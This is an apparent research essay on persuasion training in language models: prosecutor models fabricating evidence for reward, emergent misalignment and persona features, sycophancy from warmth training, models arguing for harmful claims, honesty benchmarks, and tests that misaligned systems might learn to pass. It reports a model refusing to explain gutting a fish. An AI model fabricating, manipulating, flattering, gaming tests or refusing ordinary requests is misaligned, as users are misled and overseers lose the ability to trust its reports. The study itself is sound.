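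The penalty experiments support the second explanation. The models became both more persuasive and better behaved once the reward took account of their methods, which shouldn't have been possible if persuasion necessarily corrupted a model. Llama's pitches also support this explanation, since they became more persuasive with hardly any additional misrepresentation, even under a reward that ignored its methods.

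The first explanation is still partly right, because the penalised prosecutors gained much less than the others. How much honesty reduces persuasiveness seems to depend on the listener. The juror in this game couldn't see the evidence and had instructions to believe whatever the prosecutor presented, so fabrication was about as effective as it could be. If a defence lawyer with the same list of evidence could answer each argument, an invented note might make the juror less likely to convict. The original reward might then teach the prosecutor not to invent evidence, even without the penalty.

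Researchers could test this by training one prosecutor with the current juror and another with a juror who also hears from the defence, using the same reward for both. If the second prosecutor fabricated much less, the problem would be the combination of a reward that doesn't depend on methods and a listener who can't check them. The second prosecutor might still mislead by leaving evidence out, although the defence could point to what was missing. El and Zou similarly suggest that training on feedback from real people might reduce the harm, because people can use what they already know to punish false claims.

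Developers have practical reasons to use rewards that ignore how a model persuades. A company can count sales automatically, but it has to pay someone to check whether each pitch was true. El and Zou add that the company benefits from a successful pitch, while the harm from a deceptive one usually falls on the public. When they tried to train a commercial model through OpenAI's service, it rejected their election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

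### Training models to be right but unpersuasive

A more radical proposal is to stop rewarding persuasiveness and train models to be good at finding correct answers but bad at convincing people of incorrect ones. Developers would give the model questions with known answers and have human judges assess its responses. The developers would reward the model when judges accepted a correct answer, as in ordinary training on human approval, but penalise it when judges accepted an incorrect one.

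Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and people accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 57% of the accepted answers are right. Training on approval alone would reward the model for raising either acceptance rate. The proposed reward would encourage it to lower the acceptance rate for wrong answers. If that rate fell to 20%, then 80% of accepted answers would be right, even though the model knew no more than before. The model could do this honestly by showing its working and admitting doubt, which would make its mistakes easier to catch.

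A model that was unpersuasive about everything would be much less useful. If a medical system correctly warned a patient to stop taking a drug but failed to persuade her, the warning would not help her. Augustine's complaint about dull defenders of the truth would apply, especially if other developers were still training their models to persuade. Developers would have to aim for a model that is much more persuasive when it is right than when it is wrong.

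The proposal also needs questions whose answers the developer already knows. There are many of these in mathematics and programming but few in moral philosophy. A developer who had philosophers grade a model's moral arguments would risk rewarding whatever philosophers find convincing. The developer could instead train the model on mathematics and hope that its habits carried over to ethics, but the model might learn to be careful only where someone could check its answer.

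## Whether persuasion training changes how a model behaves elsewhere

A model that invents evidence when it plays a prosecutor may still be honest when a user asks it to plan a holiday. Training might have changed only how it behaves when told to persuade, or it might also have changed how it tends to behave in other tasks. Wei and colleagues found fabrication that carried over to other persuasion games, but finding out how far the change goes requires tests that don't ask the model to persuade anyone.

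### Emergent misalignment

There is good evidence that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task.

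Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on good advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned.

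Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward is only a number, so it gives the model much less information than thousands of written examples would. Wang and colleagues infer that general misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

They also trained models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks, which is closer to what happened to Wei and colleagues' prosecutors. These models did not become broadly malicious, but they deceived people more and did more to undermine human oversight. A developer who trains a model to persuade should therefore check for ordinary dishonesty as well as for openly harmful advice, such as advice to rob banks.

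### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to the characters, or personas, that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. A model can become better at giving bad car advice by learning many separate mistakes about cars, or by imitating someone who gives bad advice about everything. If training strengthens that imitation, the model will give bad advice on other subjects too.

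Their evidence comes from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They broke these down into features and found one that was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in other models to pretraining documents, where they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

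Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model takes on one generally evil character. They measured how similar each test question was to the training examples, using the model's activations before the harmful training. The trained model tended to give worse answers to questions that were more similar, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. They found no such consistent pattern when they told a model without the harmful training to act evil. Changing only the format of the training examples, such as by rewriting medical advice as computer code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

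The researchers also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a "misalignment direction" from its activations. Removing the direction found in that model reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%. This is hard to explain if both kinds of training bring out the same misaligned persona.

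The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues found that different training sets strengthened different mixtures of features, and that insecure code produced the most unusual mixture. Training could bring out several bad characters, each appearing mainly in situations that resemble the training.

It is also unclear how to teach a model only the narrow lesson. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that models learn general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. In the paper's own experiments, misalignment usually increased as models fitted the narrow training data more closely, even when the training schedule was varied.

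We can't predict from this how persuasion training will affect a model's behavior elsewhere, because human writing contains many kinds of persuader. A model that learns to argue might come to resemble a swindler, a barrister or a doctor persuading a patient to have surgery, and the only way to find out which is to train one.

### Training on truthful arguments

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on arguments for claims about harmless topics. They started with 1,294 arguments for 56 claims and removed 280 that were deliberately deceptive. In each training example, the claim was the user's message and an argument for it was the reply.

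The test had 600 claims in six categories. The model was instructed to consider a claim and respond to a person who had given a view on it, but the instructions didn't mention persuasion. A simulated user then disagreed with the claim. Another language model judged whether the reply was an attempt to persuade the user of the claim.

For comparison, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of the model on examples of a stereotypically evil assistant. The table shows how often each version tried to persuade in its first reply.

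| Type of claim | Before training | After truthful arguments | After "evil" examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 91% | 93% | 6% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% | 29% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Controversial views | 78% | 77% | 30% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Training on truthful arguments made the model much more likely to promote conspiracy theories and led to a few shocking replies. When the claim was that the user should kidnap and torture someone's relative to force that person to obey, the original model agreed with the user that this was wrong. The trained model called the user's view "deeply troubling" and said such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

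The smaller changes are less certain. If the claims were evenly divided, there were 100 of each type, so the rise for plainly harmful acts came from four replies and could be due to chance. The 36-point rise for conspiracy theories is too large to explain that way, but the team trained the model on these arguments only once, and a second run might give different figures. The team also did no significance tests.

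The two trained models also changed in different ways. The model trained on evil examples stopped arguing for harmless facts and started arguing for harmful acts, as one would expect if it had come to prefer bad conclusions. The model trained on truthful arguments supported harmless facts as before, and its response to harmful acts barely changed, so it had not learned a milder form of the same preference.

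Chang and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations while it writes, without further training. They used patterns for being evil, flattering users and making things up, and a fourth taken from examples of persuasion. The first three changed the model's character as expected, but none of the four consistently made it more likely to try to persuade. In most categories, it tried slightly less often. This suggests that a model can sound evil without trying to persuade more often, although a different method of steering might have had that effect.

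### Whether the model argues for whatever it is shown

Every training example paired a claim with an argument for it. The model could have learned to argue for any claim it was given, and the test also gave it claims. If so, it promoted conspiracy theories because nothing in its new training taught it to treat them differently from claims about harmless topics. It need not have come to want people to believe them.

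The simplest version of this explanation, that the model learned to argue for everything, doesn't fit the results, because the model defended only 4% of the plainly harmful acts. Its earlier safety training probably still restrained it. The test also had a different layout from the training. It put the claim in the model's instructions and the opposite view in the user's message, so a model that had learned to support whatever the user wrote would have agreed with the user and made fewer attempts to persuade.

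Chang and colleagues noticed that the trained model often took a firm side where the original gave a balanced answer, and that it sometimes argued against the claim. Their score counts only attempts to promote a claim, so it misses arguments against one. The model may therefore have learned to pick a side and defend it, which would also fit its training data, where every argument was one-sided.

The finding that misalignment is worst near the training data also supports a modest reading. A test that presents a claim and asks for a response is quite similar to training that presents a claim and supplies an argument, so it provides little evidence about how the model would behave if a user asked it to fix a spreadsheet.

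Fine-tuning of any kind might have caused some of the change. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions and found that even the most highly rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more. Wang and colleagues found no such effect from good advice written by a model, so the source of the text may matter. Chang and colleagues could have checked whether fine-tuning alone had an effect by training another copy of their model on balanced discussions of the same 56 claims.

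These doubts are about why the model behaves as it does. Its propensities did become worse, and a user it talks into a conspiracy theory is no better off if the cause was a habit. The cause matters for predicting what else the model will do, because a habit of taking sides should show up in arguments, while a goal of misleading people could show up anywhere.

The experiment also counts only attempts to persuade, so it doesn't show that the model became more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) measured success with the same collection of arguments and a slightly larger model. In a trial with 835 people, fine-tuning on the arguments made the model's texts about 0.3 standard deviations more persuasive. Neither team measured both willingness to persuade and success in the same model, so different kinds of training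 data may affect each of them.

Dalmiere and colleagues first had to get their model to comply with requests to make texts more persuasive. It kept refusing even after earlier changes had reduced its tendency to refuse requests, so they trained it on conspiracy websites. This training made the model more obedient, even though the websites weren't examples of obeying users.

### Training models to be warm

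In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found a similar side effect in larger models trained to be warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

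The warm models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors than the originals, according to the abstract, but the average increase in the main analysis was 7.4 points. It grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to about 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. For example, if an unhappy user says the Earth is flat, a warm model might agree.

Unlike Chang and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues included a control for the effect of fine-tuning itself. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' loss of accuracy. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as the originals did, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

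The warm models therefore don't seem to have become generally bad or ignorant. One explanation the researchers suggest is that people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warmth and inaccuracy go together in the conversations that models learn from. Persuasion training might work similarly. If people who argue forcefully tend to leave out the other side's best points, a model that learns to sound forceful may learn to leave them out too, even if everything it says is true.

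Warmth differs from persuasion, but Ibrahim and colleagues define it as how much a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. So the training made models seem more trustworthy, but it also made them less accurate. A listener who took friendliness as a sign of honesty would have trusted the less accurate version.

### Whether good traits spread as well

If bad traits go together in a model, good ones might too. Developers could then train a model to behave well in a few situations they understand and get good behaviour in many others.

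In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained two models on mixtures of material that were 95% the same. For the remaining 5%, one model got more ordinary material and the other got conversations about health, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution. The second model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 14% to 40%.

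Something similar happens in much smaller models. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to respond well to requests for help with harassment, and others to respond well to requests for help with illegal acts. All became safer across a wide range of harmful requests. They also came to endorse statements that fitted the ethical theory behind their training, such as judging acts by their consequences. The models may have become safer because they learned to refuse anything suspicious, much as Chang and colleagues' model may have learned to take sides, but refusing more often wouldn't explain why they endorsed those statements.

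Good traits cluster only weakly. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many tests of alignment and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between pairs of tests. That is more than chance would produce, but knowing that a model scored well for honesty would help little in predicting its score on another test chosen at random.

Truthful arguments didn't improve Chang and colleagues' model, as one might expect them to if good traits do spread. A possible reason is that the arguments were true but didn't demonstrate honesty. An honest adviser mentions the weaknesses of her case, and none of the examples rewarded the model for doing so. Jagadeesh and colleagues built their conversations around hard cases in which the good response was often the less convenient one. To improve a model's character through persuasion training, a developer would probably need examples of speakers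 who conceded a point when the evidence was against them.

### Whether the clustering is shallow

Others think the clustering of good traits would matter little in a much more capable system. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls emergent misalignment minor good news. It accepts that training on one good behaviour may bring others with it, which could make relatively weak AI systems more useful, but gives two reasons why this wouldn't make a superintelligence safe.

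Whatever a model treats as goodness is probably an approximation. It might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. An older model refused to explain how to gut a fish because it classed this as unethical. That mistake did little damage, but a similar one by a system powerful enough to reshape the world could do a great deal.

The other is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. Current models profess virtue or vice after a little training, depending on the kind. On this view, researchers have been studying the personas a model adopts, when what matters is the mechanism that determines which one it adopts.

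Some of the experiments support this. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment from Wang and colleagues' model, and a similar number of examples of good health advice worked nearly as well. A person whose morals changed that easily would not seem to have had firm ones. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that what a model learns from narrow training weakens in unfamiliar situations, and a superintelligence would presumably meet many of those. However, Li and colleagues studied only harmful training, and by the same reasoning bad traits should fade too.

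Jagadeesh and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They trained their models to give unsafe medical answers and found that the one with the beneficial training did not become as bad as the other. Its good conduct was therefore more than superficial, though they say further work is needed to explain why it lasted. A model that resists one attempt to corrupt it might still change under stronger pressure, and none of these experiments involves a system more intelligent than the people testing it.

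The disagreement is partly about what training strengthens. If it strengthens the process that determines how a model acts, good behaviour in health conversations gives reason to expect good behaviour in new situations. If it only makes one character more likely to appear, a new situation could still bring out a different one. The evidence so far is consistent with both possibilities.

### What would show a change of values

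Showing a persuasion-trained model both a claim and its opposite could help researchers tell whether it favours the claim or will argue for either side. Chang and colleagues' model promoted 59% of the conspiracy theories. If it also promoted 95% of the statements denying them when a simulated user rejected those statements, it would be arguing for most of what it was shown. If it promoted only 20% of the denials, down from 80% before training, it would have moved towards the conspiracy theories themselves.

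Researchers could also look for persuasion in tasks that don't give the model a claim to argue about. A model with the goal of making people believe in a conspiracy might mention it in a history lesson or leave contrary evidence out of a summary, even if that meant disobeying a user who had asked for a neutral account. A model that had only learned to take sides would not be expected to favour the same conclusion in each of these tasks.

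Giving a model Ren and colleagues' test for lying before and after persuasion training would show whether it had become more willing to lie. Its activations might reveal a change earlier. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still passed every behavioural test. If training on truthful arguments also made that feature more active, the fact that the topics were harmless would be much less reassuring.

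Each comparison would need several training runs and control models trained on balanced text. It would also need larger models, since a weakness in a 7-billion-parameter model may not exist in a leading commercial system. The most informative result would be a preference that appeared across unrelated tasks and persisted despite both rewording and a few hundred examples of good conduct. Such a preference would be much harder to attribute to the format of the training data.

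## What a model's persuasiveness tells us about its values

If someone knows only that an AI system argues very well, whether this should raise or lower her trust in its values depends on how common such skill is among aligned systems and among misaligned ones. Persuasiveness was a warning sign in the invented example of 100 models only because of the numbers chosen for it. Getting real numbers would require a study that measured both persuasive success and honesty in many models. No published study seems to have calculated the correlation between them, so the best available evidence comes from studies that measured one of the two, or something close to both.

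### Honesty and scale

Ren and colleagues' test for lying covers about 1,500 situations. In some, the researchers prompt the model to invent a statistic or finish a draft that already contains a falsehood. In others, the model has to stand by a false claim it made earlier. To establish what a model believes, the researchers usually ask it a neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If its answers to the neutral question conflict, they record that it has no belief on the matter and don't count anything it says as a lie. They don't count dodging the question as a lie either.

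The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Accurate beliefs | Lies under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 23.0% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 72.1% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 76.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 44.5% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 63.0% |

The smallest model lied least, but it also had few beliefs to lie about. This accounts for part of the negative correlation between honesty and training computation. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases where a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. When they ran each situation ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, leaving out the same cases removed the correlation. The results are therefore good evidence that scale alone doesn't make models more honest, but weaker evidence that it makes them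 less honest.

Models with similar knowledge also differed greatly in how often they lied. Grok 2 and the largest Llama model had almost equally accurate beliefs, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Ren and colleagues think design decisions and fine-tuning probably explain such differences better than general capability does. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Two of the commercial models in the table, GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, were also tested in the political persuasion trials. GPT-4.5 was more persuasive, but the two models lied at almost the same rate in Ren and colleagues' test. Two models from one company are too few to establish a pattern, though testing dozens of models in both ways could reveal one.

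### Willingness to argue for harmful claims

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models would try to persuade people of harmful claims, regardless of whether they succeeded. Its Attempt to Persuade Evaluation works like Chang and colleagues' test, except that the prompt tells the model to persuade. A model judged the replies, and human labellers agreed with it on 84% of a sample that excluded outright refusals.

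GPT-4o tried to persuade the user of 59 of the 100 plainly harmful claims, which included calls for torture and mass murder. When asked directly for help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safety training apparently taught it not to assist with a crime, but often failed to stop it from trying to persuade someone else to commit one.

In February 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues) tested three models released in the previous six months. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted to persuade on the plainly harmful claims. Gemini 3 Pro did so on nearly all of them, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was still 75% after the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which described the exercise as research. It fell to about 25% when the model used more reasoning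 before replying.

All three were leading models, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The developers' choices are a better explanation. FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the tests, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that after it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about its first results, newer versions of their models made far fewer attempts. Willingness can also rise quickly. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its refusal rates on five kinds of harmful topic fell from between 9% and 39% to 2% or less. They didn't measure whether its skill changed.

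A model that refuses to argue for a massacre may still be dishonest about ordinary subjects such as pensions. Tests of whether models will argue for harmful acts also measure what a model does when told to persuade, so they are closer to tests of obedience than of its values. But they do show that highly capable models can range from almost never to almost always attempting harmful persuasion when told to.

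According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models did, but found no clear evidence that it succeeded more often. The average odds that it would change someone's view had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were so wide that the true change could have been much larger or close to zero.

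### Persuasion and honesty in the same models

The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, who put six models through 13,590 scenarios. Two of their tasks are especially relevant:

- In the debate task, a model argued for a false claim before three AI jurors, while Claude Opus 4.7 argued for the truth. The score was how often the model moved the jurors' average belief at least 10 points towards the falsehood.
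- In the sales task, a buyer asked a model five factual questions about a product. The score was the share of answers that were false or misleading.

The debate score measures persuasive success, and the sales score measures dishonesty. When the prompt permitted manipulation, the rank correlation between them was −0.54, and the model that was best at misleading jurors misled buyers least. With only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time, so this is weak support for the optimists. The debate scores also depended much more on what the jurors already believed than on which model was arguing.

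Across the ten pairings of the first five tasks, the average correlation between dishonesty in one task and dishonesty in the other was only 0.055. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured its own candidate by 19.7 points on a 20-point scale when it sat on a hiring committee with permission to manipulate, but only about 19% of its answers to buyers were misleading or false. If dishonesty in one task predicts so little about dishonesty in another, there may be no single quality of "good values" that persuasiveness could predict.

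A model's success in persuading someone is also weak evidence of how it did so. When Akbulut and colleagues instructed Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative techniques in conversations about public policy, the share of its replies that used them rose from 8.8% to 30.3%. The instruction made no significant difference to how many people changed their beliefs or agreed to sign a petition, though it did increase persuasion on some measures in finance and health. Some techniques may have backfired, since people moved less towards the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt.

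If a larger study found a correlation between persuasion and honesty, the correlation would still need an explanation. More capable models might do better on both measures, or seem less honest because they have more beliefs to contradict. Developers also differ, and in the political trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, accuracy varied widely among the models that companies had trained themselves. Safety training also affects persuasion scores, because a model that refuses to argue for a harmful claim will score badly even if it could have argued very well.

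A correlation between persuasiveness and honesty could help predict a model's values even if it only reflected which companies make persuasive models. But most people know which company made the model they are using. Persuasiveness is useful to them only if it predicts honesty among models from the same company, and an industry-wide comparison wouldn't establish that.

### How far a convincing case should raise trust

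Without measured rates, it is still possible to work out how much a convincing case could show. Let $p$ be a listener's initial trust that a system is aligned. Let $a$ be the chance that an aligned system would convince her of its good faith, and $m$ the chance that a misaligned one would. If the system convinces her, her trust should become

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,m}$$

Suppose she starts at 70%. The table shows where she should end up.

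| Aligned system convinces her | Misaligned system convinces her | Trust if convinced | Trust if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 76% | 54% |
| 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 99% | 95% | 71% | 32% |
| 60% | 80% | 64% | 82% |

In the first row, 56 of every 100 systems would be aligned and convincing, and 18 misaligned and convincing. The listener's trust therefore rises to 56/74, or about 76%. In the second row, both kinds of system are so persuasive that she learns nothing about their alignment from being convinced.

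The third row shows that a small advantage for aligned systems adds little to her trust when misaligned ones nearly always succeed. Even if every aligned system convinced her, her trust could rise only to 71%, because 95% of the misaligned ones would convince her too. As misaligned systems become better persuaders, the most a convincing case can add to her trust shrinks towards zero. There is no similar limit on how far her trust can fall. If aligned systems persuade less often because they refuse to use tricks, as in the last row, a convincing case should lower her trust.

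Hearing many convincing arguments from the same system doesn't solve the problem. If ten conversations were independent tests at the rates in the first row, and all ten convinced her, her trust would rise to about 98%. But a misaligned system that has learned what convinces her will probably convince her again, so the later conversations provide much less evidence than the first.

The hardest part is knowing how often aligned and misaligned systems each persuade people. A listener who never learns which systems were misaligned can't tell how often they convinced her, and people in Jones and colleagues' experiments failed to detect bad advisers without feedback. A misaligned system that can predict what an aligned one would say can say the same thing, which makes the two rates more similar.

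### Whether to ignore good arguments

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find job applicants with the basic skill of believing arguments, by which he meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander thinks many people are right not to do this. His example is history books that argue for incompatible theories. A reader who isn't an expert may find each author convincing in turn, so she learns little from being convinced by the latest one.

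This is the second row of the table applied to arguments instead of systems. If false theories of ancient history would convince her as often as true ones, she should keep her earlier belief, which will often be the view of most historians. However, she will then also ignore the rare outsider who is right. The policy makes most sense in subjects where she can't check anything and a mistake would do serious harm, and much less when a mechanic tells her that a tyre is flat, because she can go and look.

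A user can estimate how easily an AI could mislead her by asking it, in separate conversations, to argue for each side of a question she knows little about. If she finds both arguments convincing, she shouldn't put much weight on how convincing she finds a third argument from it.

Philosophy is an especially difficult case because there is often no agreed way to check the answer. Some people in online discussions of AI alignment have hoped that a person's own AI could protect her from philosophical arguments that someone had optimised to persuade her. The AI might warn her that an argument was one-sided, or that a different one would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wanted to read it.

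But bad arguments can persuade people too. If a persuasive case exists against almost any position, the AI could truthfully give its warning about every letter, including the correct ones, and the warning would no longer help her choose. Asking the AI for the best counterarguments might only expose her to a second set of persuasive mistakes. The warning would be more useful if the AI could identify a false premise or a missing fact that she could check herself.

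### Written rules against manipulation

Users sometimes try to argue AI models into misbehaving. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it makes exceptions where mistakes would be very serious, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The January 2026 version also tells Claude to keep to a few absolute prohibitions even when it meets a seemingly compelling argument for breaking one, though Claude may admit that the argument is interesting.

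The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid models from steering users to serve the model's own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. They also set some rules that developers and users can't override, so a clever argument from either isn't supposed to change them.

Firm rules also help the people who supervise a model. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* worries that if Anthropic caught Claude doing something suspicious, Claude could give a complicated justification, for example that it had lied to prevent a catastrophe and had no time to persuade anyone. Staff might disagree about whether to accept this, and the company might miss a serious warning. The commenter thinks misbehaviour would be clearer in a model trained simply to obey, because people could agree that it had disobeyed without first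 judging its excuse.

This argument is stronger for more persuasive models, since they can produce better excuses whether or not the excuses are true. But a written rule is only evidence of what the developer wants. Ren and colleagues found that telling a small Llama model to be honest and truthful raised its honesty score by only about 12 percentage points.

### Better evidence than eloquence

Good evidence about a system's values is a result that aligned systems would usually produce and misaligned ones usually wouldn't. Suppose 90% of aligned systems and 30% of misaligned ones would pass a test of honesty under pressure. A pass would raise the probability that a system is aligned from 70% to 87.5%, and a failure would lower it to 25%. If 80% of aligned systems and 60% of misaligned ones would be convincing in conversation, a convincing conversation would raise the probability from 70%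 to only about 76%, and an unconvincing one would lower it to about 54%.

Such a test might resemble one of the tasks that Zaman and colleagues used. Each model sorted a manager's email under a hidden instruction that discouraged it from passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. When the prompt also permitted manipulation, four of the six models wrongly held back those messages between 25 and 72 percentage points more often than other messages. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, showed essentially no such bias. Nobody has to judge how good a model's arguments are, because the researchers know which messages it should have passed on.

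A single test of this kind isn't enough. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved well with email but was only in the middle of the group in the debate and sales tasks. Incentives matter too. In a bargaining task, five of the models almost stopped lying when the penalty exceeded any possible gain. A model that is honest only when lying wouldn't benefit it could pass many tests, so testers need to include situations where a lie would benefit the model and be hard to discover.

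If misaligned systems learn to pass tests, the tests lose their value as evidence, just as eloquence does. If misaligned systems could recognise a test and passed it 85% of the time instead of 30%, a pass would raise trust only from 70% to 71%. Zaman and colleagues didn't measure whether their models recognised the tests. Evidence that a system can't easily fake is therefore especially useful, such as records of its training or signs in its activations like the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found.

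A model's choices may also reveal values that its speeches don't. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between many possible outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet with all the cash or hiding a product defect from a client. Models that put a higher value on the honest outcomes tended to lie less under pressure. The correlation was about −0.5 or stronger, depending on how the researchers treated missing beliefs. A model could give false answers about its preferences, but researchers can compare its answers with what it does.

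Follow-up questions can also help detect lies. After GPT-4o had responded under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it, outside its assigned role, whether what it had said was true. In 83.6% of cases, its answers matched their own verdict on whether it had lied. A model determined to deceive would presumably deny lying, so a denial proves little, but an admission is strong evidence and takes only one more question to get.
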